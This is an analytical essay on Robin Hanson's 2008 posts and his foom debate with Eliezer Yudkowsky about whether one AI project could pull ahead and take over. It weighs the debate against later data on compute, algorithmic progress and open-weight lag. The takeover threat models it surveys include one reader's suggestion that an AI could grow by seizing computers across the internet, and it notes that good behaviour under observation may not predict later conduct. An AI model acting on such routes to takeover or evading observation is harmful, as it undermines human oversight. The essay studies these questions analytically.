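# Hanson's "Friendly Teams" and "Friendliness Factors": when can one project pull ahead of all others?

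## Hanson's question and the test case of Engelbart's team

"Friendly Teams" and "Friendliness Factors" are two short blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson, dated 15 and 16 November 2008. In both, Hanson asks when a single project could outrun everyone else, leaving the rest of the world dependent on its goodwill. He had artificial intelligence in mind, because some AI theorists expected a small group, or even a single machine, to find a way to improve itself rapidly and grow from minor to dominant while the rest of the world stayed behind. Such an outcome is a local takeover, and "foom" is the debate's slang for the runaway self-improvement behind it.

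The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote, and led into a debate between them that lasted into December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Its first six chapters are their posts of 12 to 18 November. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on how to build an AI that would be good for people however powerful it became.

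In a post on 18 November titled "Setting the Stage", Hanson summarized where he and Yudkowsky agreed and disagreed. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. Hanson expected emulations (working computer copies of particular human brains) to come before any hand-coded AI, and Yudkowsky expected the reverse. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. In the reply that the book prints, Yudkowsky did not address the figure, but pointed out that the idea of an "intelligence explosion" was I. J. Good's, not his.

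### The UberTool business plan

Hanson approached the question by looking at how tools improve one another. One type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aiding can run in a circle, as when A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set improves quickly, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that these storms usually die out, and that no more than three in human history have lasted long enough and reached far enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

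He then asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has picked out a set of mutually aiding tools and wants millions to push them through such a storm. It will sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and focus on making its own tool developers more productive. It will stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even that tiny chance.

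Readers of Overcoming Bias mostly declined to invest. One checked the company against the standard requirements of venture capital, found no advanced prototype, and declined. Another objected to the secrecy because past storms had always drawn on the outside world for money and feedback, and a sealed company would deprive itself of both. A third pointed out that a successful UberTool would be stronger than any government, so nobody could enforce a shareholder's rights against it. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of brains, as he thought farming was too low a standard.

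### What happened to Engelbart's laboratory

The next day Hanson offered a real case, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Hanson said Engelbart had come closest, of all the people he knew, to carrying out such a plan. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed using computers to improve people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart called his method bootstrapping. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald 2002) describes it as building a tool, testing it while still inventing it, and refining it, with the laboratory's own staff as the first to benefit.

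The loop was real. Christina Engelbart writes in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a biography of her father, that the programmers kept their system's source code, specifications, bug reports and design documents inside the system itself. On 9 December 1968, Douglas Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, linked text, shared documents and live video conferencing, most of them for the first time.

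Hanson thought Engelbart's project was close to an ideal case for a takeoff. Engelbart had understood long before others that computers would be the most powerful invention of his century, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and had a skilled team working for years on tools that improve tools. But Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* that the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything." Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

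Histories from outside the debate broadly support this, though the laboratory lasted longer than Hanson's summary suggests. According to the Computer History Museum, the grants dried up after 1969, when Engelbart's chief supporter, Bob Taylor, left ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Taylor then joined Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto and began hiring Engelbart's people, including several of his closest lieutenants. But the laboratory carried on. It grew to 47 people at its peak, Christina Engelbart writes, and from 1974 it served outside organisations over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. SRI sold the commercial rights to the system to Tymshare in 1977, and what remained of the laboratory moved to that company a year later.

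Hanson held that Engelbart had not missed any key insight, and doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones. No single team can supply all the small ones, which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools.

There is decent evidence for this. Engelbart's team expected people to type on a one-handed keyboard by pressing several keys at once, and hardly anyone ever has. Users on the network found the system hard to learn. The Computer History Museum contrasts it with the World Wide Web, which came two decades later with a bare minimum of Engelbart's features but could be used by a newcomer within minutes. Engelbart was right about the large ideas but wrong about many of the small ones, at least for the public.

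Yet the laboratory also failed for reasons that had little to do with insights of any size. Bardini and Friedewald describe a group that was breaking up. In 1972 Engelbart made his staff attend weekly discussion groups, where they complained about his habit of going off alone and returning with surprises. Some then took a commercial self-awareness course, and Engelbart encouraged this by offering to pay half the fee. The laboratory had also agreed to run the ARPANET's information centre. In October 1973 one of its managers, Richard Watson, wrote that the staff were using the same software for research and for the service, and that the service often came second. A reader of Overcoming Bias similarly argued in 2008 that foresight was never the limit, because such a project also needs marketing, timing, luck and managerial ability, and it would be odd for one small group at SRI to excel at all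 of them.

So the case does not isolate the effect of self-improvement, which Hanson wanted to measure. Even a team with strong self-improvement might have failed if it had Engelbart's troubles, and a well-managed team might have done no better if its self-improvement was weak. The case shows only that years of working inside its own tools did not give this team a visible edge large enough to survive a funding cut.

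Some people worry that a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, will improve itself and take over the world. Hanson ended "Friendly Teams" by asking what makes that scenario reasonable if UberTool is not.

### How much one failure proves

Hanson put the burden on the other side to say how a self-improving AI would differ from Engelbart's team. He had no proof that an AI could not do what UberTool planned, but his demand is fair, because much of what people say about self-improving AI was also true of Engelbart's group: it started ahead, it worked on its own tools, and each gain helped with the next. The team's failure shows that foresight, a head start and a loop of mutual improvement do not guarantee a takeover, even together.

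The case of Engelbart's team is limited evidence about UberTool, because Engelbart never tried the other half of the plan, which was to keep the tools private. He demonstrated his system to a thousand people who could copy it and volunteered to host a service for the whole network. Hanson credited him with never suggesting that his team might take over the world. It is hard to say whether secrecy would have helped. It would have kept Engelbart's ideas from Xerox, but if Hanson is right that progress takes thousands of small insights, it would also have cut the team off from most of them, and the team would have fallen behind sooner.

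We can learn even less about AI from Engelbart's case. Every improvement in his loop had to pass through human engineers, and a better text editor left their ability to invent about the same. The case is no evidence of what happens when the tool does the inventing. Yudkowsky based his explanation of Engelbart's failure on this difference, and wrote in a later post on Overcoming Bias that a tool which was itself a mind would be "a different story".

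A disagreement about method underlies this. Hanson relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth, which let him put animal brains, farming and industry into one series and ask what the next member would look like. Yudkowsky answered on 18 November in "The Weak Inside View". He argued that past cases are the best guide when the new problem has similar causes, but that they mislead when the causes themselves change. His example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so he thought replacing them with minds running a million times faster should change it, whatever the past sixty years looked like. He claimed only that progress would speed up, not by how much. Hanson replied that he put the chance of his historical series failing to continue at between a quarter and a half. That is consistent with his figure of less than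 1%, since the series could break in many ways that leave no single AI dominant.

The answer depends heavily on which past cases are counted, and Yudkowsky and Hanson each count too few to settle much. Under "Friendly Teams", Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier times when something did take over the world, and added that he did not mean farming or industry. Judging by his other posts, he meant the first self-copying molecules and the human brain, which both left their rivals far behind. The two most recent transitions on Hanson's list, farming and industry, instead spread to many peoples and firms.

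In a later LessWrong thread, *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, readers proposed other cases. One suggested the atomic bomb, and another replied that the United States was not a small team. A third suggested generals who seize governments, and someone replied that a coup needs an army's cooperation. Neither example contradicts Hanson's claim. He granted that small teams have sometimes gained disproportionate power very suddenly, but he could not recall one that did so by rapidly improving its own tools.

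The most useful comment in that thread applies ordinary business reasoning. A firm can put its profits into growing or into becoming more productive. A productivity trick costs the same to discover whether the firm is large or small, but a large firm applies it to far more output. UberTool is small and spends almost everything on productivity, so we should expect it to lose to rivals that simply grow. The commenter suggested two ways an AI might avoid this problem. It might grow at the same time, by taking over computers across the internet, and it might work with no humans in the loop.

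### Two meanings of "friendly"

The word "friendly" in Hanson's titles caused trouble at once. He used it for the old problem of judging whether a few people who suddenly gain power over others will treat them well. Hanson was sure that people who saw such a change coming had always used "the usual human ways" of judging. On this view, the need for trust comes from the size of the lead, so a tool company or an army that pulled far ahead would raise the same question as an AI project.

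The first version of "Friendliness Factors" went further and called an innovation "unfriendly" in the sense that it let one competitor severely dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias that he used the word to describe an AI's final goals and eventual behaviour. In his sense, a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly "Friendly", which he capitalised, if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title, and wondered whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to say that dominance forces people to worry about friendliness. With that change, Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and proposed several more.

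Another commenter thought the repair did not go far enough. This reader argued that the danger is irreversible damage, and that whether one winner or a whole economy of competitors runs the world is "orthogonal" to it. People with primitive technology cannot do much harm whatever they intend, but with present technology human control is barely sufficient to prevent catastrophe. With far stronger technology, competition among many parties could itself be fatal, and narrowing the gap between first and second place would hardly help. Hanson's posts have no answer to this. They treat a more equal race as safer, which is right if the danger is a dominant winner, but equality offers little protection if the danger is what all the racers are building.

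Hanson took up that distinction on 5 December in a post on Overcoming Bias titled "Friendly Projects vs. Products". Project friendliness concerns whether the builders' race will produce winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. Product friendliness concerns whether the creatures they build will cooperate with them or rebel. Hanson had been unsure which kind people meant by "friendly AI".

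Hanson proposed an economist's remedy for the first problem, which he illustrated with the board game *Imperial*. Its players are bankers who lend to the great powers of the First World War era. A player whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Rival AI projects could likewise buy shares in one another, share information or merge, and the main obstacle would be the distrust that hampers all human cooperation. He thought the second problem was less likely to catch a project unprepared, because its leaders have strong reasons of their own to avoid a rebellion. If they failed, it would mostly be because they overestimated their control over their creatures.

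Yudkowsky answered that the second problem was his concern, "without the tiniest trace of hesitation." Hanson replied that if product friendliness is the worry, the trouble is the most biased project leaders. If everyone agreed that the problem was serious, he wrote, all the projects would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow the work down enough to keep track of it. He added that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices combine what they know, might produce that agreement better than any one person's design for a safe AI.

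Yudkowsky granted that careless people were part of the problem but denied that caution would be enough. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record the exchange, he wanted an AI that could rewrite itself a billion times without altering its final goals, and those goals had to be exactly right from the start. Nobody had the mathematics for either. Testing could not replace that mathematics, because the tests would differ from the situations the AI would later face. Good behaviour from a weak AI under observation is poor evidence of how a strong AI that nobody can stop would behave. Hanson asked why watching AIs develop through near-human levels, and slowing down where needed, should reveal nothing about their later values. He also asked why it would not be enough to convince most other researchers that the problem was that hard, since they would then work on it too.

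That first question is a good one, and Yudkowsky's remark about testing only partly answers it, because imperfect evidence can still be worth having. But Hanson's remedy has a drawback. A project with rivals close behind may not think it has time to slow down and check its creatures. A long lead makes the builders more dangerous to everyone else, which is a reason to want a close race, but it also gives them time to be careful, so someone who mainly fears what they build may prefer that one project have a long lead.

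Either way, much depends on how large the lead becomes. The two November posts that open the debate treat this somewhat loosely, and neither contains a probability or a formal list of conditions for a takeover. "Friendliness Factors" begins with several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and lists the factors that determine how far the best firm will beat the rest.

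## What makes one competitor much better than the rest

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson scored each firm by the quality of its product relative to its cost. He asked how far the best score would be above the second best, the average and the worst, and called this spread "success variance". When this variance is large, competitors should worry more that this round of competition will be their last. The post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, lists fifteen factors that affect the spread.

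| Factor | What it means | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Competitors start with unequal resources | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Past wins make the next win easier | Widens it |
| Grab it first | A resource costs much less to seize and defend than it is worth | Widens it |
| Competitor count | More firms compete | Narrows it over the second best, widens it over the average |
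| Competitor effort | Firms work longer or spend more before anyone scores them | Widens it |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| Interdependence | Firms need inputs from one another | Narrows it |
| Information leaks | Rivals learn what the best firm is doing | Narrows it |
| Shared standards | Common designs help rivals use leaks | Narrows it |
| Legal barriers | Law stops firms sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
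| Antitrust | Society limits how much a few can win | Narrows it |
| Sharing deals | Firms own parts of one another or share values | Mixed: they tolerate a bigger lead but share more information |
| Niche density | Each firm can adapt to a different niche | Narrows it, since all may survive |
| Quality sensitivity | Buyers respond strongly to quality | Widens it |
| Network effects | Users want the same product whatever its quality | Can produce one winner, and perhaps not the best one |

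Most of these factors affect product quality. Niche density, quality sensitivity and network effects instead affect how much a firm gains from a better product, which can be surprisingly little. Yudkowsky himself later cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business.

Hanson asked readers what he had missed and added their suggestions to the list. Antitrust and sharing deals closely match the "trust-busting" and "compacts" that Yudkowsky proposed. Other readers had brought up network effects. Yudkowsky accepted the factors, so he and Hanson mostly disagreed about how large each would be for AI. Yudkowsky focused most on cumulative advantage, how differently the competitors are built, and recursivity, which is how fast a competitor's output feeds its own improvement. Hanson replied that he did not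 see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

Hanson advised anyone who fears a dominant winner to promote whatever narrows the spread between competitors. He added that someone who cares mainly about the quality of the winning product should want a wider spread.

### Two worked examples

The post contains no mathematics. Two textbook calculations, neither of them Hanson's, show how competitor count and lumpy design work.

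Suppose each competitor's quality is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected leads, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), are then:

| Competitors | Best over second best | Best over average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 2.51 |

This supports Hanson's claim that more competitors shrink the lead over the runner-up and widen the lead over the average. But the lead over the runner-up shrinks because extreme results are very rare on a bell curve. If quality followed a power law, where a few results are enormous, that lead would grow as competitors joined, so having many competitors would not keep one from pulling far ahead.

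Suppose a product's quality is the average of k independent design choices, each with a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation of quality is then σ/√k. This is σ/2 for a lumpy design with 4 choices and σ/100 for a design with 10,000, so the lumpy product's quality varies 50 times as much. Among ten firms, the best would beat the average firm by 0.77σ with 4 choices, but by only 0.015σ with 10,000.

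That result relies heavily on the choices being independent. Suppose instead that a good team does everything slightly better, so that any two of its choices have a correlation ρ of 0.1. The spread is then σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which gives 0.57σ for 4 choices and 0.32σ for 10,000. The first is less than twice the second, whereas with independent choices it was fifty times as large. Thousands of small choices therefore keep competitors close together only if no competitor is better at all of them, and intelligence is an obvious candidate for what could give one competitor that advantage.

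### Have first movers gained less over time?

Hanson supported his case with history. He wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He credited the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards.

In *History of Transition Inequality*, from June 2008, Hanson estimated that invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali. The rest came from locals who picked up farming fast enough to survive. He thought that starting the industrial revolution had raised Western Europeans' relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

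The number of descendants is a poor measure of who dominated the industrial age. Hanson granted that Western Europe gained more in income, and European states ruled much of the world without outbreeding it. The example of early life is weak for a different reason, since nobody knows whether it had rivals. Yudkowsky doubted that there were earlier replicators, now lost to history. If the first known replicator had no rivals, its success is little evidence of how far a winner pulls ahead of competitors.

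The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested three reasons why first movers had gained less each time:

- **Fewer generations per doubling.** If a head start lasts for a fixed share of the time in which the economy doubles, a doubling that spans fewer generations gives the leaders less time to outbreed everyone else. Hanson put the doubling times at about 250,000 years for hunters, 900 for farmers and 15 for industry in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics of the Singularity*. At 25 years to a generation, that is 10,000 generations, then 36, then less than one.
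- **Better sharing of information.** When groups cannot learn from one another, an insight spreads only as its holders displace everyone else. When they can, the others survive by adopting it.
- **Wider interdependence.** Groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially relative to outsiders.

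Hanson thought the trends in information and interdependence were fairly robust, but warned that the first reason was sensitive to generation times. It probably fails for AI, because he expected the next economy to double every week to a month, and copying a program can take minutes, so a single doubling could contain thousands of generations.

When Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier world takeovers, Hanson referred him to this post. In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky objected that a trend misleads once its causes change, which seems right here. Farmers' neighbours could learn to farm, and Britain's neighbours could build factories, because they were human and could copy what they saw. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, and Hanson later gave this as a reason humans left them so far behind. So the trend towards equality applies to competitors who can use one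 another's discoveries. If a leading AI made discoveries that only a mind like its own could use, the split between humans and chimpanzees would be the better precedent. Hanson wrote in 2013 that the historical comparison was a useful but weak starting point.

In June 2011 the two men debated this comparison at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and led 45–40 in a vote before the debate, but Hanson led 33–32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and a reader of the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* doubted that anyone could name a winner when so many votes were missing. Hanson also gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians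 usually win such debates.

In their debate, Hanson compared intelligence to New York, which is good because of thousands of little things. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a function. He pointed to science, where one core method let people make rapid progress in many separate fields. Hanson answered that science had needed enough people communicating with one another, not a change to the brain. In a summary days later, he wrote that the question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking were. He expected them to be minor, and predicted that future machines would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources.

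### Does AI advance in large steps?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw "big lumpy, lumpy innovations" that had greatly improved a system's performance. He had once worked in AI, and had noticed that researchers' papers always included a diagram of the system's architecture, though the good systems mostly seemed good because somebody had put in a lot of work. He proposed building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort to see how much each mattered. An architecture that improved performance by 10% would hardly affect the race, but one that improved it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team that far ahead.

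Hanson based his default expectation on other fields. In every academic discipline, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the largest jumps in locomotive speed were a small part of the total improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was something of a jump, but thought it no larger than earlier jumps in computing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, have since run something close to Hanson's test. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models with modern components removed and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Removing most components less than doubled the computing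 needed. The gains also overlapped, so a set of changes that would have made training 21.7 times more efficient if their separate gains multiplied made it only 7.9 times more efficient when combined.

One change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, behaved differently in that its advantage grew with the amount of computing. The older LSTM works through text one piece at a time, while the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, processes a whole passage in parallel. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy target and about a 29th to reach a harder one. If the trend extends to the computing budget of a typical notable model of 2023, which was far below that of the very largest, the switch cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total reduction by a factor of 3,360. On a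 logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, the switch supplied 72% of that progress. Together with a better rule for dividing computing between model size and training text, it supplied 88%.

The Transformer is a large lump by the standard Hanson set in 2019. The factor of 352 is uncertain, because it comes from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale with the same care. But even the measured factor of 29 is well above 10. Still, the Transformer does not resemble a sudden breakthrough that puts its inventor too far ahead to catch. It looked like a moderate improvement on small models, and developers had to spend heavily to get the rest of the gain, by which time everyone in the field had read the paper.

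Progress since the Transformer looks much more like what Hanson expected. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. Improving a collection of text takes a lot of scraping, filtering and testing, which is close to what Hanson meant by many small contributions. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text, and that the newer designs may have been useful mainly for keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

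In a third study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for any lasting advantage that individual companies might have. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of computing from the effects of progress shared by all developers and of anything specific to one company. Among the best models, computing explained 80–90% of performance. The computing used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods was worth a factor of 7.5.

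Companies differed by as much as 61-fold in how efficiently they used computing, but mostly on smaller models. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers and DeepSeek's only 2.3 times, yet nobody would say Microsoft is that far ahead of DeepSeek in AI. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between stronger and weaker models from the same company. If a company had one powerful secret, we would expect all of its models to benefit.

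All three studies mostly leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the past two years came from it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to models which reason at length before answering improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training. That move may be another lump, more recent than the Transformer.

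Hanson also used smooth progress to argue that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, but this does not count against his view of lumpiness, because a 5,000-fold increase in computing can bring very fast progress without any one large insight.

### How unequal is computing power?

If computing power explains most of the difference between the best models, resource variance matters more than lumpiness, and a developer could pull ahead by having far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading American developers were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

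| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest had about 2.8 times as much computing power as the smallest, and the top two were too close to rank with confidence. These gaps are small compared with how fast computing power grows. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and at that pace a 2.8-fold gap is about nine months of growth. The gap would also have a modest effect on quality. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, 2.8 times the training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 59%, if nothing else changed.

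Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data so far cover only the largest American developers, so these five exclude the leading Chinese laboratories, and that including smaller developers would widen the spread. The totals also combine computing used for research with computing used to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, and a rival with fewer users could put a larger share into research.

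Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together were using less than that, probably under 4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

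The near-equality among developers depends partly on how chip owners use their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, including Google. If Google gave all its chips to DeepMind, DeepMind would have nearly three times what OpenAI was using. Google has a reason to keep renting chips out because it earns money when its customers grow, which is the interdependence on Hanson's list. It would have less reason to do so if it came to believe that winning the race was worth more than the rent.

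## Whether rivals can copy a leader's advances

Google can withhold its chips from rivals, but its discoveries would be harder to keep from them. Hanson's case relied heavily on that difficulty. Leaks help rivals most when firms use shared standards, because an improvement to one product fits another only if the two work in much the same way. Sharing deals give the leader a reason to help, since a firm that owns part of its rival gains when the rival improves.

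A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that when one design takes over a market, information passes between firms more easily, which can keep any one firm from getting far ahead. Another reader brought up employees who change jobs, which Hanson counted as another way of sharing information. Xerox, for example, got much of Engelbart's know-how by hiring his people.

Hanson had also said that information leaks more easily than it used to. A reader named Tim Tyler objected that Google had not released its page-ranking algorithm and that nobody had found out how James Simons invested. Simons was a mathematician whose hedge fund had made enormous profits for two decades with secret methods. Someone replied that Google had described the core of its algorithm in a patent and kept back only the details. But if quality comes from thousands of small details, as Hanson believed, a firm can publish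 its core idea and still stay ahead, so the patent only weakly supports his claim about leaks. Still, secrecy protected Google and Simons only within their own lines of business, and did not let either of them take over the world.

### Why Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay put

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" in early December 2008. He argued that rivals would struggle to use an AI's improvements even if they had them. Nobody could buy a body of learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but the program still had to do its own learning.

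He gave the example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so even if both run the same source code, their thoughts are effectively in different languages. Sharing thoughts is harder still if their designs differ. He thought an AI could also change its own code far more easily than it could sell those changes to an AI of another design. A few abstract insights might be worth selling, but an AI able to understand and install them could already do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then. The improvements, and the further gains built on them, would stay with the AI that made them.

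Yudkowsky argued against the idea that many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills and grow together as an economy. He attributed this view to Hanson but warned that he might have it wrong. He doubted that such specialists could exist, because human abilities depend on many parts of the brain working together. An AI that could do biology research would therefore need most of a mind, and could then learn other jobs. He compared an AI that could do such research but not learn other jobs to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

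Yudkowsky wrote that even if AIs did trade improvements, humans could not adopt them, because brain cells fire at most about a hundred times a second and nobody designed the brain for upgrades. He compared humans in an economy of fast minds to a country in which no one can invest. Economists usually answer that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky replied that the gain disappears if training, supervising and checking the weaker party costs more than its work is worth.

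Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always start out in many different forms and then converge on one that later seems obvious. He mentioned steam-powered cars, mail sent through pneumatic tubes and Engelbart's tools as forms that lost. On this view, the incompatible AI designs of 2008 were to be expected in a young field. He expected commercial developers to try much harder than academics to match standards, and those who stuck with odd designs to fall behind.

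Hanson also thought an AI would need far more content than a project working alone could supply. His example of sharing was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge for programs to use. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said it does, but it also inherits a sense of which patterns to look for, and its parents teach it the rest. He thought an AI would likewise have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know.

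Hanson replied to the point about humans a day later. He expected emulations to rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and thought that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. That is a reason to think humans might survive and keep what they own, but not that they could keep up with emulations.

### How language models share what they learn

Hanson was right about standards. Most leading language models are versions of the Transformer. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten designs from January and February 2026, all for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The designs came from companies in several countries, including Arcee AI in the United States, Ant Group in China and Cohere in Canada. The same parts recur so often that Raschka could refer readers to an earlier article for many of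 them. One is mixture-of-experts, in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks work on each piece of text. The comparison leaves out closed models, whose developers publish much less about their designs.

Language models also avoid Yudkowsky's apple problem, because two models may represent an apple quite differently inside but both read and write English. A developer can therefore have a strong model answer questions and train a weaker one on the answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a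 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without needing to know how o1 worked inside.

Qwen is a ready-made body of learned content that others can build on, the kind of thing Yudkowsky said nobody could buy. He was describing AI in 2008, and he said that anyone who expected this to change would have to make the case. That change has since happened. He was right, though, that the leading systems would be general minds rather than many specialists.

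Hanson's remark about "pure fantasy" has also held up poorly. Developers train a fairly uniform architecture on enormous amounts of text, without having to write down common sense by hand. Hanson was right that an AI would need the human heritage contained in that text, but he greatly overestimated how hard it would be for the AI to absorb it.

Copying has limits. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Open-weight developers also withhold information about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. If better data matters more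 than better designs, as Patel and Han's results suggest, developers may be giving away the less valuable part. Google similarly patented the core of its algorithm but kept the details secret.

A leader may also have advantages that rivals cannot copy from its models' outputs. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull away by training their models directly on feedback from users. Rivals cannot collect the reactions of the millions of people who use those models.

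### How far behind the copies are

Open-weight models offer a rough test of how quickly advances spread. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

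Others have used different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's equivalent index for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

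| Source | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, for a model released in June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
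| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

All of these lags are under a year, which is strong evidence that advances spread to other developers. But the lag is longest on private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. If so, the shorter lags make rivals look closer to the leader than they are.

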